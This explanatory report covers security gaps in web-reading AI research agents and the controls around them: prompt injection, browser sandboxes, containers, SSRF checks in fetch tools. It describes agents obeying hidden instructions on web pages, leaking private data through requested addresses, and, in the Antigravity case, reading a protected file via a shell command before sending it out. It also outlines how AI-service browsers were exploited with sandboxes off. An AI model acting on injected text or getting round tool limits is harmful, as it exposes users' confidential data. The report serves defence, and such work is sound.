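# Security gaps in web-reading AI research agents: browser sandboxing, malware scanning, data-loss prevention and human approval

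## Research agents, prompt injection and residual risk

A research agent is a language model that repeatedly searches the web, opens pages and files, and writes a report from what it read. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one called Deep Research. According to Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, these agents read hundreds of pages within minutes to tens of minutes and produce a structured report with citations.

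Strangers wrote most of the pages a research agent reads, and the agent often reads them while it has access to information that strangers should not see. A hostile page can attack the software that opens it, deliver a malicious file, or contain instructions that the model follows as though the user had typed them. Browser sandboxing, malware scanning, data-loss prevention and human approval are ordinary computer security controls that each address part of this problem. All four are older than language models and were not designed for a program that may follow instructions in any text it reads.

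### One research run

An analyst at an investment bank might use an agent to research an unannounced merger. The agent has a web search tool, a fetch tool that requests a web address and returns the content, and read access to a folder of confidential merger documents, including the draft offer, the valuation and letters between the two companies' lawyers. The fetch tool runs no scripts, and the agent has no email account and cannot run code. The analyst asks how competition authorities have treated similar mergers over the past five years, and what that means for this one.

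To plan the run, the model splits the question into smaller ones, such as which mergers are comparable and on what grounds the authorities ruled, and opens the folder to see what the deal involves. It then writes a search query, which goes to a search company's servers, and receives titles, addresses and short extracts. The model picks an address and passes it to the fetch tool, which requests a web page or PDF from that site's server. The server may belong to anyone. A parser, an ordinary program with no language model in it, then strips out the markup and keeps the text. Many parsers also keep text that a person viewing the page would not notice, such as white letters on a white background.

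That text is added to the model's context, the single sequence of text that the model processes each time it produces output. The context already contains the developer's instructions, the analyst's question, passages from the merger documents and the pages fetched earlier. The model uses all of this to write its next query, or it stops searching and writes the report. Luo and colleagues report that one session can contain tens to hundreds of these rounds.

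A research agent bases each query on what it has already read, so a page it fetches early can redirect the rest of the run. Older retrieval-augmented generation systems are less exposed because they look up passages in a curated collection, usually once per question, and an attacker must first get something into that collection. A research agent reads the open web, where anyone can publish. It also sends information out throughout the run, since every query goes to the search provider and every request goes to someone's server before the analyst sees the report.

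### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is text in a page, file or email that the model treats as an instruction although the user did not write it. An attacker can do this without access to the agent by putting the text somewhere the agent will read it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most researchers assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They attacked Bing's GPT-4 chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, and found that instructions on the page worked even when the user could not see them.

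*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an everyday example. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. In jailbreaking, by contrast, the user tries to persuade the model to break its own rules. Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two often dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor, when it puts their own users' data at risk.

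Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) likewise attributes the vulnerability to instructions and retrieved data sharing one context, with no enforced boundary between them.

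Developers use special tags to mark which text came from the user, which from a tool and which from the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to rank these sources. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how far the tags govern the model's internal processing. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same each time, the probe could learn only from the tags' effect on the activations.

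The researchers then put a whole conversation inside user tags, including passages in the style of the model's own reasoning. The probe gave those passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning, the same as with the correct tags. It also classified text that sounded like a user as mostly user text when it was inside tool tags, where a command planted in a web page would appear. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion between roles to 70% where it measured the most. This correlation does not prove that style is the cause, but a related test comes close. Rewording the injected text to remove the imitated style while keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The tests focused on models from 2025, including GPT-5, and newer models may distinguish the roles better.

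Better labels would not fully solve the problem, though, because an agent has to act on some of what it reads. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email requesting a travel refund and stating that the department head has approved it. The approval is a factual claim, not a command, and it may be true. An agent can't do its job if it ignores all such claims, but if it accepts them, it will eventually accept a forged one. They therefore argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this type without also blocking some legitimate requests.

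To test whether existing filters help, they built 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which either claimed an authorisation or made a neutral request. Two of Meta's injection classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test is hard by design, since the classifiers saw only the email, which could not show whether the authorisation was real. The impossibility argument is limited in the same way, because it assumes that the agent cannot check the claim anywhere else. An agent that can look up the approval in a trusted system, or ask a person, is in a better position.

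Results for newer models are more encouraging. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, that it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 720 attacks based on 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Willison reports that none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in "auto mode", in which software instead of a person vets the agent's actions. This is strong evidence of progress, but only weak evidence that the models are immune. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% (at 95% confidence). If only the 72 scenarios were independent, the upper limit would be about 4%. Attackers can also try methods that the test did not include. Willison worries about a set-up guide that tells a coding agent to download a package which then steals the data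 itself, so that every command the agent runs looks routine.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that studies of defences show partial risk reduction but no general solution. An attacker can also mislead a research agent without using instructions, by planting a false claim in text for the agent to repeat in its report. Defences that look for instructions do not catch such claims.

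### The lethal trifecta

To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that meets all three conditions of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outward. Such an agent can read the attacker's instruction, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such theft between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed most of the holes promptly, usually by blocking the specific channel used to send the data out, which left the model as susceptible to injection as before.

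A research agent has two of the three from the start, because it reads untrusted content and sends something out with every search or fetch. Access to private data varies, and the analyst's agent has a folder full of it. The agent can send that data out in the web addresses it requests, which is easy to overlook because it has no email account or upload button. Whoever runs the server for an address can log every character of it, so an agent that puts a figure from the valuation into an address has disclosed the figure to that server's owner.

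Willison thinks the only dependable protection is to remove one of the three. He dismisses filters sold as catching 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. Deleting the analyst's folder would work, but the agent could then produce nothing specific about the deal. Cutting off untrusted pages would end the web research. The remaining option is to restrict the outward channel, which Willison considers generally the easiest of the three to limit. David C reports a related rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading a stranger's web page would then have no access to the merger folder, because the stranger has none.

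The trifecta describes deliberate theft through the model, but an agent can also leak private information without reading any text from an attacker. Luo and colleagues describe MosaicLeaks, a benchmark of 1,001 research tasks that link private company documents to the public web. An observer who saw only the agents' search queries could infer the research topic and even answers to private questions. Agents that did the tasks better tended to put more context in their queries, and so leaked more. In the analyst's case, a query containing both companies' names and the word "merger" may be enough to reveal the deal.

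### Four designs and what each exposes

How much an injected instruction can achieve depends on what the agent's developers connected to the model. A fetch tool that runs no scripts exposes the least, but it still passes a page's text to the model, its files to a parser and the requested addresses to outside servers. Those addresses can be enough to leak private data. Anthropic had limited the fetch tool in its Claude chat product to addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, which should have stopped the model from putting private data into an address. But the tool also accepted links found on pages it had already fetched, and the researcher Ayush Paul built a site where the agent's choice of links spelled out information about the user. According to Willison, who described the case in July 2026, Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. The site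 showed its hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetcher, which made the attack harder for a person to spot. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

A headless browser is a full browser that software runs on a server without displaying a window. Developers use it because many sites assemble their text with scripts, so a plain fetch tool receives an almost empty page. However, the browser also runs code written by strangers on the agent's machine. A flaw in the browser can let that code take over the process that handles the page, even if the model doesn't follow any instructions.

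An agent using a browser signed in to the user's accounts can read whatever those accounts contain, not just a folder that someone chose to share, and it can act in them too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, describes two products that handle this differently. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser carries on by itself once the user has given it a task. Security researchers showed in 2025 that Comet could execute text on a malicious page as commands, and that a crafted web address could make it extract data from connected services.

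An agent that can run code can bypass restrictions on its other tools. In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor showed this with Google's Antigravity, a programming tool whose agent could browse the web and run commands. A web page with instructions in tiny type led the agent to collect passwords and code from the user's project. Antigravity's file-reading tool couldn't open a protected file, so the agent read it with a shell command, then sent the contents out through its browser. Google listed this kind of data theft among the known issues it was working to fix.

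Products mix these designs. For example, ChatGPT Agent has both a browser and a command line, inside a virtual computer with limited network access. The ranking above is also rough, because a code-running agent on an empty machine with no network may be safer than an agent using a signed-in browser.

### What the controls do, and what they leave

A browser sandbox uses operating-system restrictions to confine the browser processes that handle page content, so a hijacked process can do little. A malware scanner classifies a file as malicious or not based on its hash (a short fingerprint of its contents), patterns, structure or behaviour. Data-loss prevention (DLP) inspects outgoing data for sensitive content and can block, redact or report it. An approval gate stops the program until a person approves or rejects a specific action.

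None of these four controls removes prompt injection. An injected instruction can pass through a browser sandbox and a malware scanner because it is plain English text, not a browser exploit or a virus. Data-loss prevention and human approval apply later, when the model has already followed the instruction and is trying to act on it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *residual risk* in its glossary of security terms as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of an AI risk framework that the institute is now revising, treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. A control can therefore reduce either the likelihood or the harm. Training a model to resist injection makes a successful attack less likely, and taking the valuation out of the folder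 makes one less harmful.

Small risks add up over many attempts. Suppose an agent obeys 0.4% of the hostile pages it reads, the upper limit consistent with the 720 attempts above. If each page is an independent attempt, the agent has a 98% chance of obeying at least one in 1,000. David C tells organisations to treat injection as a residual risk that no product will remove, and says a system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model. NIST also wants providers to document the residual risk, partly because it falls on users and other people who had no say in the design.

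### How often developers document the controls

The AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, records 45 fields of information about each of its 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. Several of these fields relate to the controls described here.

| What the public documents describe | Agents (of 30) | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing or virtual-machine isolation | 9 | Mainly developer tools and browser agents |
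| Approval for high-risk steps such as signing in or paying | 4 | Browser agents |
| Confirmation before file edits and commands | 3 | Command-line agents |
| A "watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 | ChatGPT Agent, ChatGPT Atlas and Opera Neon among them |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 | Consumer products |
| No guardrails at all | 9 | |

The AI Agent Index lists "None found" for isolation for 21 of its 30 agents, meaning that the researchers found no public information about it. They reserved "None" for confirmed absence, so some of these agents may be isolated. According to the Index's *Further Details* page, the researchers used public material and ran no experiments on the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% had replied by publication, and only four gave substantive comments. The researchers read documents in English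 and Mandarin, so they may have missed safeguards described only in other languages. Companies may also choose not to disclose their defences. For the 13 enterprise products in the Index, which businesses use to build their own agents, isolation often depends on the customer. Seven of these products offer guardrails for the customer to set up, and their documents describe no containment.

The counts have also changed since the University of Cambridge's February 2026 press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, which reported 198 empty fields out of 1,350 and five agents with known security incidents or concerns. The paper now gives 227 empty fields and eight such agents.

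Documenting a sandbox also doesn't prove that it works, and nobody tested the nine that are documented. None of the 45 fields in the Index is specifically about malware scanning or data-loss prevention, so the Index doesn't show how many agents scan the files they download or inspect what they send out.

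## The browser sandbox: containing code that a web page runs

Vendors use the word "sandbox" for several kinds of isolation, so the nine agents with documented isolation in the AI Agent Index may not have the same protection. A browser sandbox confines only the processes that handle page content, and any research agent with a headless browser needs one.

The analyst's agent has only a plain fetch tool. Suppose the bank replaces it with a headless browser, because some competition authorities publish their rulings on pages that stay blank until scripts run. The browser will probably be a version of Chromium, the open-source project that Google builds Chrome from, and run on a Linux server.

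### How Chromium confines a page on Linux

Chromium divides its work among several processes. A privileged browser process manages the others and can reach the machine's files, while renderer processes do the risky work of interpreting pages and running their scripts. When a renderer needs an outside resource, such as an image, it sends a request to a more privileged process, which checks the request and carries it out. This lets the renderer run with almost no access of its own.

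*The Linux Sandbox*, a document in Chromium's source code, describes two layers that remove this access. The first uses namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a process its own limited view of the system. Chromium starts each renderer in new namespaces, where the renderer cannot see other processes or open a network connection directly. Its file system is an empty, read-only directory, and Chromium removes any administrator privileges it inherited.

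The second layer is seccomp, which filters system calls. These are requests from a program to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. Chromium supplies a short program that the kernel runs on every system call from the renderer to decide whether to allow the call. Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes the layer's main purpose as protecting the kernel, since an attacker can't exploit a flaw in kernel code that the filter makes unreachable.

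On desktop systems, including Linux, site isolation limits each renderer process to pages from one site, usually a registered domain such as example.com. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* explains that the browser process checks a renderer's messages against its assigned site, so a hijacked renderer can't get another site's data simply by requesting it. Site isolation has been the default on desktops since Chrome 67, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*.

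Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* assumes that an attacker who has taken over a renderer can run any code inside the sandbox and forge messages to more privileged processes. The attacker still shouldn't be able to read another site's pages, cookies or passwords. The document also lists gaps in this protection. For example, a compromised renderer can read images from other sites by default.

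Chrome also has a "V8 sandbox", which is easy to confuse with the browser sandbox. V8 is Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the V8 sandbox isolates the memory that holds a page's script objects from the rest of the renderer process. An attacker who exploits a flaw in V8 usually has to escape the V8 sandbox to control the renderer, and then escape the browser sandbox to control anything outside it.

### Containers, gVisor, microVMs and remote browsers

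A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network that shares the host's kernel. Docker builds containers from namespaces and seccomp filters, the same Linux features that Chromium uses, but applies them to the whole browser instead of to each renderer. If the agent's program runs in the same container, an attacker who takes over an unsandboxed renderer can reach the agent's passwords and working files without breaking out of the container.

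Docker's filter also has to suit almost any program. Docker describes its default profile as "moderately protective" and says it disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls. A renderer needs far fewer calls than programs in general, so Chromium's filter can be stricter.

Other designs add more isolation between the browser and the host. Google's gVisor is a user-space kernel, a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's system calls itself. A microVM, such as one made with Amazon's Firecracker, is a small virtual machine with its own complete kernel. A remote browser runs on a separate machine, often a vendor's, and returns only the text or an image of the page.

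| Isolation | What it surrounds | What an attacker inside must break to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Browser sandbox | Each renderer process | A more privileged browser process, or the part of the kernel that the filter leaves open |
| Container | The browser and whatever runs beside it | The host's kernel or the container software |
| User-space kernel | A container | The user-space kernel, then the host's kernel through the few calls still open to it |
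| MicroVM | A whole small operating system | The virtual machine software, usually after taking over the inner kernel |
| Remote browser | A separate machine | The program that receives the results, or the network between the two machines |

A configuration mistake can make any of these layers easier to escape. A careful team might combine them by running a sandboxed browser inside a container, and the container inside a microVM.

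The shared kernel is the container's main weakness. Docker blocks several system calls, such as those for io_uring (a fast interface for reading and writing data), because attackers could use them to break out of the container. It also blocks access to the kernel's cryptographic functions because a flaw (CVE-2026-31431) let a program inside a container gain extra privileges.

A remote browser keeps a hijacked process off the agent's machine, but the provider may run that browser without a sandbox. In *Start browser with sandbox enabled*, a GitHub discussion from May 2024 or earlier, a user of one hosted-browser product asked why Chrome always started with its sandbox off. The maintainer replied that the product turned the sandbox off because it shipped without a suitable seccomp profile. The product may have changed since, but a customer should ask whether the sandbox is on.

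### Why servers run Chromium with the sandbox off

Chromium has to create namespaces to build its sandbox. Docker's default profile blocks the system calls that create them, so Chromium often cannot set up its sandbox inside a container. Chrome then crashes with the error "No usable sandbox!". Since release 23.10, Ubuntu Linux has included a security rule that causes the same crash for some copies of Chrome even outside a container.

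The quickest remedy is to start Chrome with the switch `--no-sandbox`. The *Troubleshooting* page (version 24.6.1) for Puppeteer, a widely used library for controlling Chrome from software, describes running without a sandbox as "strongly discouraged". However, the page's instructions for GitLab's build service and the Heroku hosting platform call for that switch.

Playwright, Microsoft's equivalent library, offers a ready-made container image that runs the browser as root, the Linux administrator account. Running as root disables Chromium's sandbox. Playwright's *Docker* page explains this and advises against using the image for untrusted websites, but a developer who copies only the first command will miss the advice. *Always run Chrome/Chromium with the sandbox*, an independent tutorial from Puppeteer Guide, points out that AI coding agents can also generate code containing the switch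 that disables the sandbox. A team can therefore end up without the sandbox even if no one chose to disable it.

Without the sandbox, an attacker who controls a renderer controls everything that the browser's user account can reach. The attacker can start programs and read files, including passwords that developers often store in environment variables. At the bank, the attacker could read the merger folder, if it is on the same machine, and the key that the agent uses to call the model. Training the model to resist prompt injection would make no difference, because the attack doesn't involve the model.

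### Tencent's tests of AI products

In February 2026, Li and Wang of Xuanwu Lab, a security research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, published a white paper on browsers inside AI services. They tested several AI products and found that multiple let an attacker run code on the server outside the sandbox. The affected products together have more than a billion users. They describe four cases without naming the products.

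In the first, an AI search product opened only trusted sites. One of those sites had links that forwarded visitors elsewhere, and the researchers used one to send the product's browser to their own page. The browser was Chrome 120 with its sandbox off. The researchers combined a publicly known flaw with a V8 sandbox bypass to take control of the server.

The second product had an up-to-date browser for reading pages and an older one for taking screenshots. The screenshot service accepted only pages from the product's own domain, so the researchers got the product to republish their hostile page there. They ran code in the older browser but could not open a file that an unsandboxed process could have read, so they concluded that the sandbox was on. They could still make the browser send a request to the cloud provider's internal metadata service. Blocking such requests depends more on network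 rules than on the sandbox.

The third product removed script tags from pages to stop scripts from running, but HTML has other ways to start a script, and the filter missed one. The product used Chrome 121, in which three flaws together gave control of the server. All three were in V8 or V8's own sandbox, and none allowed an escape from the browser sandbox, which suggests that the browser sandbox was off here too.

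In the fourth case, a search product refused to open the researchers' test address, but their server recorded a visit three days later. The product had an undocumented crawler that opened addresses from users' earlier queries in Chrome 122 with the sandbox off. The researchers again took control of the crawler's server.

Google released Chrome 120, 121 and 122 between December 2023 and February 2024. The white paper doesn't date the tests, so the browsers' exact age at the time is unclear, but flaws in each were already public. N-day flaws are publicly known flaws that have a patch but remain wherever nobody has installed it. The white paper also doesn't give the number of products tested, so the four cases show that the problem occurs at large companies, but not how common it is.

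The second case is the most useful for judging the sandbox, because the browser was out of date and the attackers got code running in it. With the sandbox on, they didn't take over the server. They got further than they should have, but the outcome was much better than in the first and fourth cases.

### Turning the sandbox back on

The standard fix is to change the container's settings so that Chromium can create its namespaces. The documentation offers two ways to do this, with conflicting advice about which is acceptable.

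One way is to give the container SYS_ADMIN, a Linux capability that grants some of an administrator's powers. According to Puppeteer's documentation for version 22.3.0, its official image needs SYS_ADMIN because the browser runs with the sandbox on. The capability also governs many other operations, including mounting file systems and loading programs into the kernel, according to Docker's list of system calls. Puppeteer Guide considers it far too broad and recommends it only to teams that have no alternative and knowingly accept the tradeoff.

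The other way is a custom seccomp profile. Playwright recommends one for crawling untrusted sites, together with a separate user account so that the browser doesn't run as root. Its profile is Docker's default plus three system calls, `clone`, `setns` and `unshare`, which create and join namespaces. Docker recommends leaving the default profile unchanged. Allowing the extra calls is risky because a program that can create namespaces can reach kernel code that normally only administrators can use, which helps an attacker who has already escaped the browser sandbox.

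Li and Wang mention both methods without choosing between them. The custom profile seems better because it opens three calls instead of granting a broad set of powers. Either is much safer than `--no-sandbox`, which removes the first barrier an attacker meets. A team worried about the extra kernel exposure can put the container inside a microVM.

On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, Puppeteer Guide recommends turning on user namespaces for the browser's containers, so that an administrator inside a container is only an ordinary user outside it. Some managed clusters may not preserve this setting, so the guide advises checking for it in the running containers.

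Pages load just as well without the sandbox, so a successful page load doesn't show that the sandbox is working. The guide suggests launching the browser exactly as the real service does, then inspecting its processes. The launch command should not include `--no-sandbox` or `--disable-setuid-sandbox`, and the renderer processes should show seccomp restrictions. Running the browser as an ordinary user is also good practice, but it doesn't replace the sandbox, since an attacker with that user's access can still read the user's secrets and call internal services.

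### Removing features and watching the browser: SEChrome

A server that only extracts text doesn't need most of what a browser can do. Li and Wang estimate that about 16% of Chrome's high-severity flaws between 2023 and 2025 involved graphics, and about 23% involved the compiler that V8 uses to speed up JavaScript. Launch switches can turn both off, which they say would eliminate nearly 40% of the flaws. Turning off the compiler makes scripts slower, so it is more suitable for an agent that reads rulings than for one that operates complicated web applications. The security gain is probably smaller than 40%, because an attacker who knows several flaws can pick one in a component that is still on.

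Li and Wang also released SEChrome, an open-source wrapper that monitors the browser's system calls. It blocks the browser from opening any file or starting any program that is not on its allowlists. If the lists are well chosen, a hijacked browser can read only harmless files and run only harmless commands.

SEChrome can filter system calls in the kernel, using seccomp, or in a separate process, using ptrace, a Linux feature that lets one program trace another. The ptrace version can check each call in more detail but takes longer. The researchers measured the slowdown on three standard browser benchmarks, using Chrome 143.

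| Benchmark | Slowdown with seccomp | Slowdown with ptrace |
|---|---|---|
| Speedometer (overall performance) | 0.69% | 33.10% |
| MotionMark (graphics) | 0.05% | 23.72% |
| JetStream (JavaScript and WebAssembly) | 1.82% | 11.31% |

Elsewhere, the white paper gives these overheads as under 1% and about 20%, which roughly match the averages (0.9% and 22.7%) but omit the 33% slowdown in overall performance. The faster mode requires the SYS_ADMIN privilege, which some managed container services don't allow, while the slower mode needs no special privileges.

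SEChrome blocked every attack in its makers' own tests on older versions of Chrome. The white paper lists five of the flaws these attacks exploited, which were found between 2021 and 2024 in components ranging from the JavaScript engine to an image decoder. But an attacker who knew SEChrome was there might try harder to stay within its lists.

Li and Wang also recommend two simpler measures. The container's file system should be read-only except for a temporary directory, so that an attacker can't leave anything behind. Ideally, each task should also get a new browser that the service destroys afterwards. Many AI services instead share a pool of long-running browsers among users, so a single hostile page could tamper with other people's results.

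### Crawl4AI: an attack through the launch settings

Crawl4AI is an open-source tool that opens web pages in Chromium and converts them into text for language models. In June 2026, *GHSA-r253-r9jw-qg44* (2026), an entry in GitLab's security advisory database, reported a flaw in the tool's server with the maximum severity score of 10. Anyone who could send the server a request could add launch switches for Chromium, and some switches make Chromium start another program. The server didn't require a password by default, so an attacker could run any command inside the server's container with a single request.

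The command in this attack ran as part of starting the browser. The attack therefore required no flaw in Chromium, and even a perfect browser sandbox wouldn't have stopped it, because the sandbox confines page content. Crawl4AI's developers had tried to fix a related problem in version 0.8.9 by banning certain Chromium switches, but their list covered only network settings. Chromium has so many switches that such a list will almost certainly miss some. Crawl4AI 0.9.0 fixed the flaw.

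The bank's own developers should therefore choose the launch settings in advance, and neither a user's request nor the model should be able to change them. Any service that controls the browser should also require a password, even on an internal network.

### How fast AI finds and exploits browser flaws

Language models have greatly increased the number of known flaws in Chrome. In early 2026, Google built a bug-finding system on its Gemini models. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the system found a sandbox escape that had been in the code for more than 13 years and would have let a hijacked renderer trick the browser into reading local files. The Hacker News' *Three Recent Chrome Releases Fix 1,442 Flaws* (2026) reports that Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 flaws, more than the previous 23 major versions combined. Chrome 151 fixed another 370, of which Google itself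 had reported 349.

The number of flaws fixed in Chrome stayed high in the autumn. Chrome 156 fixed 353 in October (Arghire, 2026, *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes*). Chrome 158 fixed 204 in November, six of them critical, and AI had helped to find two of those six (Arntz, 2026, *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help*). An update on 1 December fixed 229 more. *Chrome patches 229 security flaws* (PCQuest, 2026) counts 21 critical flaws among these, ten of them reported by a researcher at Anthropic, and says that Google's notice mentioned no attacks using them.

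A server that installed Chrome 158 on 19 November and then waited two weeks would therefore have been missing at least 229 fixes. Most of those flaws would be of little use to an attacker on their own, but Chromium's code is public, so attackers can compare the versions before and after each fix to work out what was wrong. Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* warns that attacks on patched flaws become easier and cheaper once a fix is out, and recommends installing every update promptly instead of waiting for one that looks serious.

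Models can now do much of the work of turning a fix into an attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 41 patched V8 flaws. For each flaw, a model receives the vulnerable version and the patch and has to write a working exploit. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process on 21 flaws. No other model gained full control with the same tools, although one did so on two flaws with its own software. In a browser, full control of the V8 process is equivalent to taking over one tab, so the attacker would still have to escape the browser sandbox.

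On a second benchmark, only Mythos Preview and one other model frequently wrote exploits for the Linux kernel, which ordinary containers rely on for isolation. These results date from May 2026, and Cheng and colleagues expected models this capable to become widely available within six to twelve months.

A weaker model can build a browser exploit with human help. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security firm used Claude Opus in April 2026 to build an exploit for Chrome 138, the outdated version inside the chat application Discord. The work took about a week, with about 20 hours of human guidance, and cost $2,283 in model fees. The attack needed only two flaws because Discord ran its main window without a sandbox. With a sandbox, it would have needed a third, and the researcher lost patience before trying that.

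Anyone who wants a bank's merger plans can easily spend a week and a few thousand dollars to get them. Updating the browser every month or two is no longer tolerable, though it may once have been for a server that few attackers would bother with. Google is moving to a new major version of Chrome every two weeks and security updates every week, and is testing two security updates a week. Google says it takes one or two days to assess a known flaw, fix it, test the fix and release it, and that the wait for people to restart Chrome can then add significantly to the risk of an N-day attack.

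On servers, the delay is different because a container keeps running the browser version in its image until someone builds a new image and replaces the old containers. Playwright and Puppeteer Guide both recommend pinning the exact browser version in the image, so that everyone knows which version is running. Pinning is sensible only if an automated process updates the version, tests it and deploys it within a day or so of each browser release.

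Google argues that the large number of fixes is good news, since each one removes an opportunity for attackers. This is true for a browser that updates quickly, but an outdated one remains exposed to a growing list of flaws that attackers know about. Even the newest version contains flaws that nobody has reported yet, and the sandbox is the main protection against those.

### A fetch tool that runs no scripts

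The analyst's original fetch tool has no browser, so it doesn't need a browser sandbox. It can't run a page's JavaScript, and the flaws in V8 don't affect it. For an agent that reads mostly static pages and PDFs, avoiding a browser is safer than sandboxing one.

This holds only if the tool has no script engine at all. The third product in Li and Wang's tests was also supposed to run no scripts, but it was a full browser behind a filter that failed. Turning scripts off inside a browser is more reliable than filtering them, but it leaves the rest of the browser exposed. Two of the flaws used to test SEChrome were in an image decoder and a library for transforming documents, not in the JavaScript engine.

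A service may also have browsers that its developers overlook. Li and Wang mention link previews, PDF generators and background crawlers, any of which might open an address that the fetch tool handled safely. Even a plain fetch tool passes hostile files to parsers, which have their own flaws. The same Linux restrictions can confine a parser, though that wouldn't be a browser sandbox.

### A perfect sandbox whose text reaches the model

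Suppose instead that no attacker can escape the bank's browser sandbox. The agent opens a page about an old merger, and the page contains an instruction for AI systems to look up the buyer's valuation and include it in their next search. The renderer displays the page correctly. The agent's program then copies the text out of the browser and adds it to the model's context, because the agent opened the page to get that text.

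The sandbox has worked as designed, but the hostile instruction has still reached the model. The model runs outside the sandbox, with access to the merger folder and the search tool. Whether it follows the instruction depends on the model and on the agent's other controls.

Site isolation has the same limit. The browser runs sites in separate processes, so a hostile site can't read a page from the competition authority. That separation ends when the agent copies text from both sites into the model's context. A microVM or a remote browser wouldn't change this, since the agent would still copy the text into the same context.

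## Limits on the networks, sites and accounts an agent can reach

Agent developers use "sandboxing" for two kinds of limit. A browser sandbox confines a process on its machine, while other sandboxes limit the agent's authority, meaning the networks it can contact, the sites it can open and the accounts it can use. An agent can misuse that authority without ever leaving the browser sandbox.

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked through a browser. The user asked it to look into a problem report on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can post one. The report contained instructions to find the user's private email address on Hacker News, a discussion site where the user was signed in, and send it to a site the attacker controlled. Opening a site, reading an account page and moving to another site are normal uses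 of a browser, so the browser sandbox did not block them.

### Requests to internal addresses

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server request an address, often an internal one, that the attacker cannot reach directly. A fetch tool is a natural target because it requests addresses that someone else supplies. Suppose the bank runs the analyst's agent on a server inside its own network, alongside a staff directory, a wiki and the control pages of several databases. Some of these require no password because only the bank's machines can reach them. A link or an injected instruction on a web page could lead the agent to one of them, and the fetch tool would pass its contents to the model like any other page.

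On a cloud server, the internal address most valuable to an attacker is usually that of the metadata service, which programs use to look up details of the machine they run on. The large cloud providers run it at 169.254.169.254, an address that works only from the server itself. If the owner has given the server a role in the company's cloud account, those details include temporary credentials for that role. An attacker who obtains them may be able to read the company's stored files from anywhere. Xuanwu Lab's researchers reached this service from a browser whose sandbox was on.

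Providers have made the service harder to abuse. Amazon's newer version requires a program to get a token with a PUT request and send it in a header before the service returns any data. This blocks a fetch tool that can send only plain GET requests, but not an agent that can run commands. The older version may still be on, so a team should check.

A browser agent on someone's laptop has a similar problem with localhost, the address a computer uses for itself. Developer tools often accept connections there without a password. *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), a talk summary by a co-founder of the agent security firm Zenity, lists "untethered localhost access" among the design choices of Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge.

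### Checks in the fetch tool

A list of forbidden names won't keep an agent out of the internal network, because anyone who owns a domain can point it at an internal address. The tool has to check the numerical address, in this order:

1. Resolve the name. The tool accepts only http and https addresses, and asks the domain name system (DNS) for every numerical address behind the name.
2. Refuse private ranges. If any of the results is internal, the tool stops. The main ranges begin with 10, 127, 169.254, 192.168 and 172.16 to 172.31, and IPv6, the newer address format, has equivalents.
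3. Connect to the address that passed the check, without looking up the name again.
4. Repeat all of this after every redirect.

Step 3 is easy to miss. Most programs check an address and then give the original name to a standard library, which looks the name up again when it connects. In an attack called DNS rebinding, someone who runs the DNS server for a domain answers the first lookup with a harmless public address and the second with an internal one. To prevent this, the tool gives the library the numerical address it checked. It must still use the original name when it verifies the site's security certificate, or ordinary secure sites will stop working.

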